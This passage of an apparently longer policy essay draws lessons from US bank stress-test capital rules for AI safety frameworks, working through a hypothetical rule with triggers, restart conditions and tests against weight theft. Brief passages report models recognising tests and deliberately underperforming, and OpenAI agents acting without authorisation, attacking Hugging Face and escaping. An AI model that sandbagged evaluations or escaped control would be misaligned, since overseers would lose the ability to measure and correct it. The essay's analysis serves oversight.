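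### Volatile requirements

The banks' most practical complaint about the US link is that requirements change sharply from year to year. The aggregate CET1 ratio fell by 2.8 percentage points in the 2024 test and 1.8 points in the 2025 test, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*. The Federal Reserve cut Goldman Sachs's buffer nearly in half, though it is hard to believe that the bank became safe enough in one year to justify this. Some of the change in results comes from the scenario. The Federal Reserve assumed that the economy would shrink by 7.8 percent in the 2025 test and by 4.6 percent in the 2026 test, but it assumed a larger fall in share prices in 2026.

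In April 2025 the Board proposed to average each bank's two most recent results. The average would change each year by half the difference between the newest result and the one from two years before. If results vary randomly, averaging halves the typical change. The Board similarly expects the package of changes it has since adopted to cut the yearly volatility of requirements by about 50 percent, according to 鲍's Chinese-language report *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*.

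Averaging does worse when a bank's risk has really changed. Suppose a bank's projected fall is 2.0 points for several years, then rises to 4.0 points because it has moved into riskier lending. With dividends of 0.6 points, its buffer should rise from 2.6 to 4.6 percent. Under averaging, it rises to 3.6 percent and reaches 4.6 percent a year later, so the bank's buffer is one point too small for that year. The Levy Economics Institute makes this objection, and adds that averaging currently raises requirements slightly because recent results have been getting milder.

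The Institute's larger complaint is about why the results have been getting milder. High interest rates raise banks' income, which the models include, but they also reduce the market value of bonds and fixed-rate loans. Regulatory capital reflects those losses only in part until the bank sells the assets. In the scenario, rates fall as unemployment rises, so the test does not cover a recession in which rates stay high. If the Institute is right, the capital requirement is too low because the formula relies on an incomplete measurement.

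### Undisclosed models and the banks' lawsuit

In December 2024 bank trade associations sued the Federal Reserve, arguing that parts of the test were opaque and that the Board should publish its models and scenarios in draft for public comment. The argument has some force, because US agencies normally have to publish a binding rule in draft and consider comments before adopting it, and a model that adds billions of dollars to a bank's requirement looks a lot like part of a rule. The bank also has little chance of finding any mistake in the model.

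The Board announced that it would disclose the models, and it set out the details in October 2025. Under the proposed calendar, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) describes it, the Board would publish draft scenarios by 15 October of the year before the test, allow at least 30 days for comments, and publish final scenarios by 15 February. The Federal Reserve's web page for the 2026 test, *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Tests 2026*, now links to documentation for the credit, market, operational-risk and revenue models. Michelle Bowman, the Board's vice chair for supervision, supported the change and regretted only that the Board had waited until "a lawsuit became inevitable" (quoted in FindKnowDo, *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*).

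Barr voted against the proposals. He points out that the Federal Reserve already described its models every year and phased in any material change over two years, and he compares full disclosure to handing out exam questions in advance. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), he also predicts that each round of public comment will lower capital requirements a little, because banks will object to every model that overstates their losses but not to those that understate them.

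Barr thought the tests had begun to weaken before any comments arrived. The proposed package included changes to the credit, market and operational-risk models that would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 and 2025 tests, or roughly $115 billion. The Federal Reserve (2025) estimated that overall requirements would not change materially, because revisions to the revenue model would offset these changes. Barr doubts the offset will last, since the revenue model would rely on banks' own estimates of some income and expenses, and banks would have a reason to make those estimates more optimistic.

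Predictability also leads banks to hold less capital. Banks keep some capital above their requirement because they don't know what the next test will bring. The invented bank might keep 11.5 percent if its requirement could be anywhere from 10.0 to 11.0 percent, but only 10.3 percent if it could calculate the requirement in advance. Banks consider the difference a saving, while Barr considers it a loss of resilience because the extra capital would have absorbed losses in a real crisis.

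### Whether banks game a predictable test

The test's results were fairly predictable even without full disclosure. In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, Glasserman and Tangirala (2015) compared published results across several rounds. Projected losses in 2013 and 2014 were almost perfectly correlated for banks that took part in both years. They also found surprisingly high correlations between losses under different scenarios in the 2014 test. They concluded that the test was arguably becoming less informative and that more varied scenarios could restore some of its value.

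This is good evidence that banks could guess their results but weak evidence that they manipulated them. Loan portfolios change slowly, so a consistent test should give nearly the same results each year. If a regulator's projected losses varied widely from year to year, banks would complain about volatility, as they already do.

Barr says some banks in the late 2010s bought "macro hedges", short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the stress test. They were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely. A bank might pay $20 million for a three-month contract that would pay $2 billion if share prices halved, offsetting $2 billion of losses in the test. In a real downturn, the contract would expire after three months and a new one would be prohibitively expensive. According to Barr, these hedges reduced some banks' projected losses by billions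 of dollars without giving them credible protection.

The episode supports both sides, because it shows that banks will pay to improve their test results without becoming safer, but also that secrecy was never complete protection. The models were still secret at the time, and banks could do this because the general shape of the scenario was well known. Supervisors eventually used their own judgement, which a formula does not include, to deal with the hedges.

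Critics of disclosure favor the precedent of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant US mortgage companies. Before 2008, their regulator tied their capital to a stress test that it had published in full as a regulation. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), whom Barr cites, found that the regulator left the model's equations unchanged for years while the mortgage market changed, and that its house-price scenario was too mild. The test showed adequate capital at both companies until shortly before the government had to rescue them. The failure had more to do with the regulator not updating the model than with gaming, so it is most relevant to Barr's warning that yearly public consultation will make models slow to change.

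The Federal Reserve published its draft 2026 scenario in late October 2025, and the test used banks' fourth-quarter balance sheets as its starting point. A bank therefore had about two months to sell assets that would lose value in the scenario, and could buy them back in January. Using balance sheets from a date before publication would remove that opportunity without keeping anything secret.

### Whether the test should set capital at all

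Barr would prefer that the Board set capital buffers by ordinary regulation instead of basing them on stress test results. Most banks outside the group of eight would keep a 2.5 percent buffer, and banks with large trading businesses would face an additional requirement to replace the capital the test now adds. Supervisors would still run the test and publish each bank's results. They could use several scenarios, change the models quickly, and, in exceptional cases, require a particular bank to hold more capital.

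His reasoning is partly legal. The banks' claim to see and comment on the models depends on those models setting a capital requirement. If the models no longer set one, the Board can keep them confidential. The same trade-off could arise wherever a test result has automatic consequences. The people affected will demand, often with good reason, to see how the tester reached the result, and what they learn will help them prepare for the test.

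The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, rejected the idea. Its head of capital advocacy told Banking Dive that decoupling was "poor policy" and would abandon the move towards transparency. Barr himself concedes that general rules would fit each bank less closely than a buffer calculated from its own losses.

His proposal also relies heavily on supervisors, who moved too slowly at Silicon Valley Bank. If the test only informs supervisors, a bad result leads to more capital only when an official is willing to challenge a large bank. Under the formula, a bad result raises the requirement automatically, and a bank that objects has 15 days to contest it. That seems a good reason to keep some automatic consequence, even if it is cruder than the present one.

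### The 2026 test, which set no requirements

In February 2026 the Federal Reserve voted to keep existing stress capital buffers until 2027. Bowman said this would let the Board correct any deficiencies in its models after hearing from the public. Barr dissented, objecting that the Board's own rules called for new buffers in 2026 and that the existing ones reflected outdated information about the banks (Barr, 2026, *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*).

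The test went ahead in June but did not affect banks' capital requirements. The Federal Reserve projected losses of nearly $708 billion across 32 banks, with their combined CET1 ratio falling from 12.8 to 11.2 percent before recovering. Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that this 1.6-point drop was the smallest since the 2020 reform. A bank with the average result would have received the minimum capital buffer of 2.5 percent unless its planned dividends exceeded 0.9 percent of risk-weighted assets.

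Because the results were mild, the freeze may well have left some banks with higher requirements than a fresh calculation would have. Even so, the regulator with the most developed link between test results and consequences suspended that link for a year by a vote of its own board, which bank executives could not have done. The suspension was public, with a stated reason, an end date and a published dissent.

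On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve voted six to one to adopt final stress test rules (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Board will invite comments on its scenarios and on major model changes every year. It will start averaging results in 2028, so that both results in the first average come from models that have been through public comment. Banks with large trading books will face two different market shocks each year, and the one that produces the larger loss will count. This makes a hedge against one particular shock less useful and provides some of the variety that Glasserman and Tangirala wanted.

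Barr cast the only vote against. 鲍 reported that Christopher Appel of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called the test increasingly hollow and wanted the Federal Reserve to stop using it to set capital requirements. Critics who want banks to hold more capital now argue against the automatic link between test results and those requirements. The banks that sued over the link welcomed the reformed version.

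### What the bank link depends on, and what AI developers lack

The US formula works because the finding, the requirement and the remedy are all measured in the same unit. A bank that loses another percentage point of capital in the test must hold another percentage point of capital. AI developers have no such common unit. If the share of novices who complete a dangerous task with a model's help rises from 10 to 20 percent, no calculation shows how much stronger the safeguards need to be. A developer can still set a threshold and say what must happen above it, but its requirements will change in a few large steps, and most of the argument will be about which side of a threshold the model is on. The European buckets are probably a better guide for AI developers than the US formula.

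The banks also know the rule before they see the result, and they cannot change the rule themselves. The Board took 17 months to turn its averaging proposal into a final rule, and it accepted public comments during that time. AI developers have also written rules in advance, in their safety frameworks, but a company can generally rewrite its own framework, and it may do so just when a result becomes inconvenient.

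Bank and AI testing differ most in who does the testing. The Federal Reserve collects the data, runs its own models and publishes the results for each bank by name. It can do this because banks must supply the data and it employs enough specialists to build the models. AI developers mostly test their own models, and outside evaluators usually get access by agreement with the company, which leaves them poorly placed to report bad results.

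Developers are closer to having a graded penalty. The invented bank lost part of its payouts for being half a point short, and regulators can apply a penalty that small without worrying about destroying the bank. If their only possible response to a bad result were a complete ban, they would be under great pressure to find that the result wasn't really bad. An AI developer could write a table like the one for bank payouts, listing the result that leads to each of its milder options, such as a month's delay or access for only a few customers. These milder steps would be easier to take on uncertain evidence.

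Two other features of the bank system would be useful to copy. The first is that every large bank must hold a buffer of at least 2.5 percent however well it does in the test, which gives some protection if the test misses a danger. The AI equivalent would be a set of safeguards for every highly capable model, whatever its scores. The second feature is that payout limits give a weak bank time to recover while it keeps operating, and the bank knows it can get out of them by keeping its profits, selling shares or shrinking. An AI developer whose model fails a test may need a safeguard that nobody has invented yet, and until then it can only restrict the model or wait.

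## Writing the rule: trigger, action and restart condition

An AI developer that wants a table like the banks' payout table has to write it one scenario at a time, because each danger calls for different tests and remedies. Suppose a developer worries that thieves will copy the weights of its best model and that someone will use the copy to kill large numbers of people. The theft would be as hard to undo as publishing the weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that thieves could distribute an unrestricted version at scale.

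### From the catastrophe back to things staff can measure

The developer first has to define the harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the UK government's risk register counts an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. The invented developer adopts the figure for deaths and works back from it:

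1. More than 1,000 people die in an attack with a biological weapon.
2. The attackers needed a model's advice to make the weapon, so the model was good enough to guide them and someone had trained away its refusals.
3. They had a complete copy of the weights and enough computers to run it.
4. An intruder or an employee copied the file out of the developer's systems.
5. The security team didn't notice in time.

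Staff can measure something at most of these steps. They can remove the model's refusals and count how many novices complete a safe task of similar difficulty with its help. They can count the people and machines able to read the weights, and time how long the security team takes to spot an intruder. They can also limit how fast data leaves. If the weights fill 2,000 gigabytes and their machines can send out only 10 gigabytes a day, a thief needs 200 days to copy them, but only four days if an engineer raises the limit to 500 gigabytes a day for convenience.

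Nevo, Karpur and colleagues drew up a fuller list in a 2024 report for RAND, a US research institute. It contains 38 distinct attack methods, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report estimates which attackers could manage each one, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states, and defines five security levels. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes the highest as one that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the most capable states.

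The yearly risk in this scenario is the chance of theft multiplied by the chance that a theft leads to catastrophe. Security mostly determines the chance of theft, and the model's abilities mostly determine what happens afterwards. If the developer will tolerate a yearly risk of 0.01 percent, the security it needs depends on the model it is guarding:

| Chance that a theft leads to catastrophe | Highest tolerable chance of theft per year |
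| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 2% |
| 2% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0.1% |

The trigger should combine a capability finding with a safeguard finding. A rule based only on capability would treat well-guarded and badly guarded models alike, while one based only on safeguards could halt work on a harmless model. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) bases its whole scheme on such pairs. In its fictional example, a model that scores 60 percent on a cybersecurity benchmark requires RAND's security level 3 to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1 percent. Once a developer sets any two of the risk tolerance, the capability threshold and the safeguard level, the third can be worked out from them.

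### Whether the risk exceeds the tolerance

Suppose the developer's analysts estimate a 5 percent chance of theft each year and a 2 percent chance that a theft leads to catastrophe. The yearly risk of catastrophe from theft is then 0.1 percent, ten times the tolerance.

The analysts can't be very sure of either figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but that is weak evidence that theft is unlikely. If five leading developers had each guarded valuable weights for three years, they would have 15 company-years without a known theft. If each developer faced a 5 percent chance of theft per year, the chance of no thefts over that period would be 46 percent. Even at 18 percent per year, it would be 5 percent. Victims may also have failed to notice a theft or kept quiet about it.

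Suppose the plausible range is 1 to 20 percent for theft and 0.5 to 10 percent for catastrophe after a theft. The two lowest figures give a yearly risk of 0.005 percent, half the tolerance. The two highest give 2 percent, 200 times the tolerance. A manager who wants to launch could correctly cite the low end, and a worried colleague could correctly cite the high end. The developer therefore has to specify in the rule whether to use the central or the upper estimate.

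This choice can matter more than the security work. If better security cuts the chance of theft tenfold, the central estimate falls to 0.01 percent and just meets the tolerance, but the upper estimate falls to 0.2 percent, which is still twenty times the tolerance.

Multiplying the two worst figures is harsh because it assumes both estimates are badly wrong in the same direction. Suppose the analysts give each range a 90 percent chance of containing the true value, their errors are independent, and each belief follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Then there is a 5 percent chance that the risk exceeds about 0.8 percent. The average risk is about 0.23 percent, because high values raise the average more than low values reduce it. That is more than double the central estimate, so a developer that decides by the central estimate would understate the risk its own analysts expect on average.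 For a harm that nobody can reverse, I think the 95th-percentile figure of about 0.8 percent is the better choice, although it would require an 80-fold cut in theft here.

The two chances also depend on each other, because different thieves would do different things with the weights. Suppose the 5 percent consists of a 4 percent chance of theft by criminals, who would cause a catastrophe 2.25 percent of the time, and a 1 percent chance of theft by a state, which would cause one 1 percent of the time. The total risk is still 0.1 percent. If new security stops every criminal and no state, the chance of theft falls fivefold but the risk falls tenfold. With a different mix of thieves, the same security work could reduce the risk by much less than it reduces the chance of theft. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

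### Where the tolerance comes from

A tolerance of 0.01 percent a year, or one catastrophe in 10,000 years, is loose by the standards of other industries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that the UK nuclear industry treats a yearly risk of death above 0.01 percent as unacceptable for each plant, and below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Those limits concern the death of one member of the public. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. The invented developer's tolerance is 100 times the highest of these.

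The tolerance also has to fit the number of scenarios it covers. US regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers in a rocket launch, then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. Campos and colleagues similarly describe the tolerance as a budget that a developer divides among dangers. If a developer's total limit is 0.01 percent and it divides this equally among five scenarios, the theft scenario gets only 0.002 percent.

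A developer can make a risk look small by choosing a convenient baseline. Many developers measure marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what other developers' models already create. If a rival has published the weights of a similar model, the theft of the developer's own model adds little marginal risk. But suppose ten developers each release a model that adds 0.009 percent. Each stays within the tolerance, but together they add 0.09 percent. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". A fixed baseline, such as the world as it was in 2023, prevents it but penalises a careful developer for risks its rivals have already created. The invented developer could report both figures and base its decision on the one from the fixed baseline, which would at least make the growth in risk visible.

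Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally set these limits, since outsiders bear the harm.

### Four kinds of trigger

Capability triggers are the easiest to apply. Testers can measure a model's abilities more reliably than its risk, so Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds and use risk estimates to decide where to set them. They would use training compute only as a first filter to identify models that need closer evaluation. The drawback of a capability trigger is that the same score can indicate more risk when circumstances change, such as when a security team loses half its staff.

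A trigger based on estimated risk takes such changes into account and lets a developer compare theft with cyberattacks in the same unit. It also creates an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each stage of an attack, so that no single assessor controls the overall estimate. They still want risk estimates to inform decisions without determining them, because the estimates are so unreliable. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the risk in nine attack scenarios but warns against using the numbers directly for decisions without further validation, partly because language models supplied some of them.

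An estimate is also of little use if no action is tied to it. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company did not slow development broadly. That may have been the right decision, but outsiders can't tell which rating would have led to a different decision.

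A safeguard trigger applies when a protection stops working, for example when a monthly check finds the limit on outgoing data switched off. The trigger depends on someone making the check. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap in filtering that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. The invented developer can guard against such a gap by treating an overdue check as failed.

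Incidents provide the most convincing evidence, but usually too late. A confirmed theft would only help the developer protect its next model, so the incident trigger has to cover near misses, such as an unexplained transfer of part of the weights file. The trigger also needs a deadline for responding. International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026) reports that researchers found warning signs two months before the attack on Hugging Face, and that OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signs of unauthorised behaviour by its agents should have led to a faster response. The trigger should not depend on the developer's own alarms either. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face announced that it had detected the attack days before OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible.

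For theft, the main trigger should probably be the joint finding on capability and security, with safeguard failures and near misses as backup triggers. The developer uses the risk estimate to set the numbers in the rule. It tightens them if a new estimate is higher, but leaves them unchanged until the next scheduled review if the estimate is lower. This removes most of the incentive to understate the risk.

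### What a test result is worth

Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, in the sense that a thief with the weights would have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the others add nothing. On average, a theft then leads to catastrophe 2 percent of the time, as in the analysts' central estimate. A test catches 90 percent of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 20 percent of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models:

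| | Alarm | Clear result | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

Two alarms in three are false, so staff will soon get used to explaining them away. After a clear result, there is still a 1.4 percent chance (10 in 730) that the model is dangerous. With a 5 percent chance of theft, the yearly risk is 0.33 percent after an alarm and about 0.014 percent after a clear result. Both exceed the tolerance, so the developer needs somewhat better security even for models that pass.

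A slower, more accurate test can recheck the flagged models. If it also catches 90 percent of dangerous models but raises false alarms for only 5 percent of safe ones, 81 dangerous models and 9 safe ones remain flagged. However, it wrongly clears 9 more dangerous models, which raises the chance that a cleared model is dangerous to 2.1 percent. The developer should keep its precautions in place during the second test, since one in three alarms from the first test is real.

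These figures assume that the model behaves normally in tests. It may not if it detects a test (evaluation awareness), and it could also deliberately underperform. If a fifth of dangerous models hide their abilities completely, the first test misses 28 of them instead of 10, and the chance of danger after a clear result rises to 3.7 percent. Adding a second test won't help if the same models recognise that one too. Testers can make their tasks more realistic, or train a model on the task to see whether its score jumps, but they can't easily estimate how much they are missing.

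Evidence from real use can fill part of the gap. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. A developer can't have that evidence when it decides whether to release a model, which is one reason to release in stages.

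### Who has to prove what

Suppose the developer considers a model dangerous if more than 10 percent of novices would succeed with its help. It recruits 30 novices, and one succeeds. The observed rate is 3 percent, but with so few people the true rate could be as high as 15 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. This result doesn't trigger a rule that requires action when tests show that the rate is above 10 percent, but it does trigger a rule that requires action unless tests rule out a rate above 10 percent.

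OpenAI and other developers have used the phrase "cannot rule out" for this stricter burden of proof. The phrase needs a numerical threshold, because no test can rule out a danger completely. To rule out a success rate above 10 percent at 95 percent confidence, the developer needs to test 29 novices with no successes, or 46 with one. The stricter burden also gives people who want to launch a reason to fund a bigger trial. Under the looser wording, they would benefit from a small trial because it can rarely prove anything.

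The burden of proof also determines how to treat an incomplete report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) states that, on the evidence in Anthropic's original report alone, its reviewers would probably have disagreed that the catastrophic risk from automated AI research was very low. Later evidence changed their view. Under a strict rule, the original report would have failed to make the case, and the precautions would have applied until the later evidence arrived.

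A safety margin covers what the test leaves out. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for a margin to allow for improvements to the model after testing, tests that fail to bring out its full ability, and safeguards that people get around, but that developers often omit it. If users of earlier models roughly doubled their success rates within a year by finding better prompts and tools, the invented developer should act at a success rate of 5 percent instead of 10. Ruling out a rate above 5 percent takes 59 novices with no successes, about twice as many as ruling out a rate above 10 percent.

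### The objection that the confidence is unreasonable

Collman, Rogero and Brewer would probably find all this too narrow. Their paper, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that presents its authors' own views. It reviews five companies' safety frameworks, in versions that have since been replaced, and argues that the companies treat a failure to find danger as evidence that there is none, despite the limits of testing that Bengio and colleagues described. The frameworks also guard against a list of foreseen dangers, while engineers in mature industries assume that they have missed something important.

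They object to developers expressing confidence without giving numbers. They want developers to publish an estimate of the total risk, including from routes to disaster that nobody has thought of, even if the estimate is a guess. A 20 percent chance of disaster calls for different behaviour from a 0.2 percent chance. They suspect that developers avoid such estimates because honest ones would make further scaling look reckless.

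If the invented developer takes this advice and its analysts add 0.05 percent for routes they haven't imagined, that addition alone is five times the tolerance, so no improvement in security against known thieves could satisfy the rule. Collman and colleagues might well accept this, since they think extinction-level disasters from frontier research are very likely and want developers to be ready to stop. A developer that disagrees has to defend a smaller number or admit to a larger tolerance, and outsiders would learn more from either than from silence.

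*Open Problems* warns that a risk score can hide uncertainty and give people a false sense of precision. Touzet and colleagues argue, in effect, that scenarios without estimates can't support trade-offs. Publishing estimates as ranges helps with both concerns, provided the rule takes the top of the range into account.

No range covers a scenario missing from the list. *Dark Speculation* (2025) accepts that nobody can list every relevant event, and proposes alternating between people who invent plausible catastrophes and analysts who estimate their losses and probabilities. This should shrink the unknown part over time, but it gives no way to tell how much remains.

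The five industries that Touzet and colleagues surveyed, including nuclear power and aviation, offer a more promising reply. All of them combine probability estimates with fixed guarantees against the worst events. Touzet and colleagues think AI's opacity makes it hard to give strong guarantees about a model's behaviour. Protecting a model's weights from theft is closer to ordinary engineering. The developer can require that no single employee be able to copy the weights, and that the machines storing them be physically unable to send data faster than a set rate. Such requirements also stop some thefts that the analysts did not foresee.

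### A ladder of actions

*Open Problems* finds that some developers treat a threshold as a tripwire and stop when it is crossed, while others use it to decide which safeguards to add. A tripwire is simpler, but it lacks the milder steps of the banks' payout limits. The invented developer therefore combines its two findings in a table of graded actions. The columns show the results of hiring skilled outsiders to try to steal the weights, and the rows show the highest novice success rate that the trial could not rule out.

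| Novices' success rate | Hired attackers never reached the weights | They reached the weights but copied nothing | They copied the weights, or the test is overdue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 5% | Normal safeguards | More safeguards within 60 days | Delay release until repaired |
| Above 5%, up to 20% | More safeguards; release only through a monitored service | Restrict access to named staff and vetted customers | Halt internal use |
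| Above 20% | Restrict access to named staff and vetted customers | Halt internal use | Halt internal use and training |

Each action has to reduce the risk in the scenario. If the danger were customers asking the model for weapons advice, delaying release would remove most of it. Delay reduces the risk of theft much less, because the weights are already on the developer's machines. It helps mainly by keeping copies out of extra data centres and by giving managers a commercial reason to fix security quickly. Restricting access helps if it lets the developer keep the weights in fewer places.

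Halting internal use can greatly reduce the risk of theft, but only if staff also encrypt the weights, take them off the network and divide the key among several people. A model on a connected server is as easy to steal when idle as when in use. Halting training keeps the developer from creating a more valuable target while thieves can still get in. The saved copies from an interrupted run are also worth stealing, so they need the same protection.

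A halt usually needs some exception, since staff may have to use the model to study its dangers, but the exception can be too broad. An early OpenAI framework allowed "safety-enhancing development" of models at its highest risk level, and Collman and colleagues doubted that the phrase excluded much. The hypothetical developer would do better to name ten researchers, put them on isolated machines and set a limit on the computing power they may use.

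When a risk is neither clearly acceptable nor clearly unacceptable, many industries require a company to keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. The developer could apply this duty in the mildest cells of the table. Critics call the standard vague, so it is a poor substitute for the fixed actions in the other cells.

### What could play the part of capital

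An AI developer can hold reserves so that obeying the rule after a surprising test result doesn't threaten the company. However, nothing it holds could make up for a catastrophe the way capital covers a bank's losses.

Spare security is the closest thing an AI developer has to a reserve. Suppose a developer tolerates a 0.01 percent chance of catastrophe from model theft, and a theft of its present model would lead to catastrophe 0.5 percent of the time. It can then accept a 2 percent chance of theft. If it has already reduced that chance to 0.5 percent, a theft of its next model could be four times as likely to lead to catastrophe without exceeding the tolerance. This reserve takes time to build. If a security upgrade takes twelve months and a training run takes four, a developer that starts both on the same day will finish the model eight months before the upgrade is ready. Partly for this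 reason, Campos and colleagues want developers to forecast a model's abilities before the final training run and prepare the safeguards in advance.

A developer could copy the banks' payout limits by tying the computing power allowed for its next model to its security. It could use up to ten times as much as for its present model if its security were a full RAND level above what the present model needs, but only up to twice as much if it just met that requirement. Managers who wanted a bigger training run would have to pay for better security first.

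A launch plan leaves room for a failed result if it has three free months after the last test, but not if a press event is scheduled for a few days later. Computing power set aside for safety lets staff repeat tests and run extra monitoring without taking machines from a product team, although it doesn't fix weak security. A developer that spends $400 million a month can survive a six-month halt with no income if it keeps $2.4 billion in reserve. Anthropic once promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause in training, but Collman and colleagues note that it later removed the promise from its framework.

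A manager can easily reduce these reserves by shortening the free months or lending the spare machines to a product team, and doing so may cause no harm for years. The rule should therefore state the minimum reserve and what the developer must stop doing if the reserve falls below it.

### Decider, deadline, restart and expiry

With the table agreed, the rest of the rule can be short:

> Hired attackers will test the security of the weights every 90 days, and a separate team will test the model with novices. The chief risk officer will compare the results with the table within five working days. If the officer misses this deadline, the strictest action in the table applies. The manager responsible for the model will carry out the action within 48 hours. The action will end only after the cause has been repaired and two different teams of attackers have failed to copy the weights. Every clear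 result expires after 90 days, or earlier if the model gains new tools or further training.

The chief risk officer could check each result against the table the company has already approved, because this officer has no launch to protect. Campos and colleagues would have the officer advise and challenge the senior managers who own each risk and make the decisions about it, but reading a result against an approved table seems different enough from making those decisions. The manager would still carry out the action. The written rule should also state any power to override the table.

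The deadline matters because evidence of danger tends to emerge gradually, and staff may keep asking for another week to confirm a worrying result. Silicon Valley Bank failed while its supervisors were still preparing to act. Under the invented rule, staff can keep investigating indefinitely, but the precautions start within five working days plus 48 hours.

Developers have written less about how a halt ends. Campos and colleagues would keep development on hold until the safeguards meet their required level. This outlines a restart condition but does not specify what counts as proof. If hired attackers have a 20 percent chance of missing a weakness that is still there, a developer that may repeat the test has a 49 percent chance of at least one false pass in three attempts. If the developer instead needs two passes in a row from independent teams, the chance that both are false is 4 percent.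 Requiring a repair before the tests also prevents managers from restarting just because somebody has revised an assumption, as managers did at Silicon Valley Bank.

The developer can restart in steps, starting with internal use by a small group and widening access later. If nobody knows how to make the repair, the halt continues, with a review every three months to check whether the evidence has changed. The people who want to restart have to supply the new evidence.

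A clear result should expire because both the model and its surroundings change. Campos and colleagues would schedule new tests according to growth in computing power and time elapsed, since better prompts and tools can make a finished model more capable. Even 90 days may be too long. Anthropic's risk report of 14 August 2026 covered events up to 15 July, and the commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought this gap of about a month would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long.

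A clear test result also becomes less reassuring as models improve. If half of all new models are dangerous instead of one in ten, the chance that a model with a clear result is dangerous rises from 1.4 percent to 11 percent, even if the test's error rates stay the same. A halt should have no expiry date, because otherwise a developer could get out of it by waiting.

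## What AI developers have committed to do

No leading AI company has published a rule as complete as the invented developer's, which has a deadline, a named decider and a condition for restarting, though most have published some of these parts. Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. When the company updated its policy page on 2 December 2026, it still listed version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, as the latest. OpenAI has version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). No replacement seems to have appeared by early December.

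The table compares these two with the 2025 frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which those companies may have revised since.

| Developer | Trigger | Action | Decider | Exceptions | Outside check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | A model, or the pace of research, crosses one of four thresholds | Planned safeguards and a written argument about the risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and a trust | A duty to delay applies only in two situations, both defined by what competitors do | Review of the written argument, required only in some cases |
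| OpenAI | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Chief executive or a delegate, after internal advice; the board can reverse | Weaker safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them | Outside tests when OpenAI thinks them warranted and feasible |
| Google DeepMind | Early-warning tests suggest that a model has reached a "critical capability level" | A response plan, then a safety argument before release and before some internal uses | Internal governance bodies | Adoption may depend on whether other developers do the same | Optional |
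| Meta | A model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, or significantly help with one | Stop development, or hold back release | Senior managers | Dangers that other tools already create don't count as unique | Outside experts advise on scenarios |
| xAI | A model answers too many dangerous requests, or lies too often, on set tests | Fix before release | xAI | Expected benefits may outweigh a bad result | Optional |

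OpenAI's commitments come closest to setting a default action that can be overridden. Anthropic's now mostly require the company to respond in writing, though it used to promise more.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy of September 2023 as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. This wording requires the company to pause if its safeguards aren't ready, so if a model is ready in March and its safeguards will be ready in June, the company has to wait three months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, also interprets the early versions to mean that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger.

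A footnote in version 2 made an exception to the promise, allowing Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. If it did so, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

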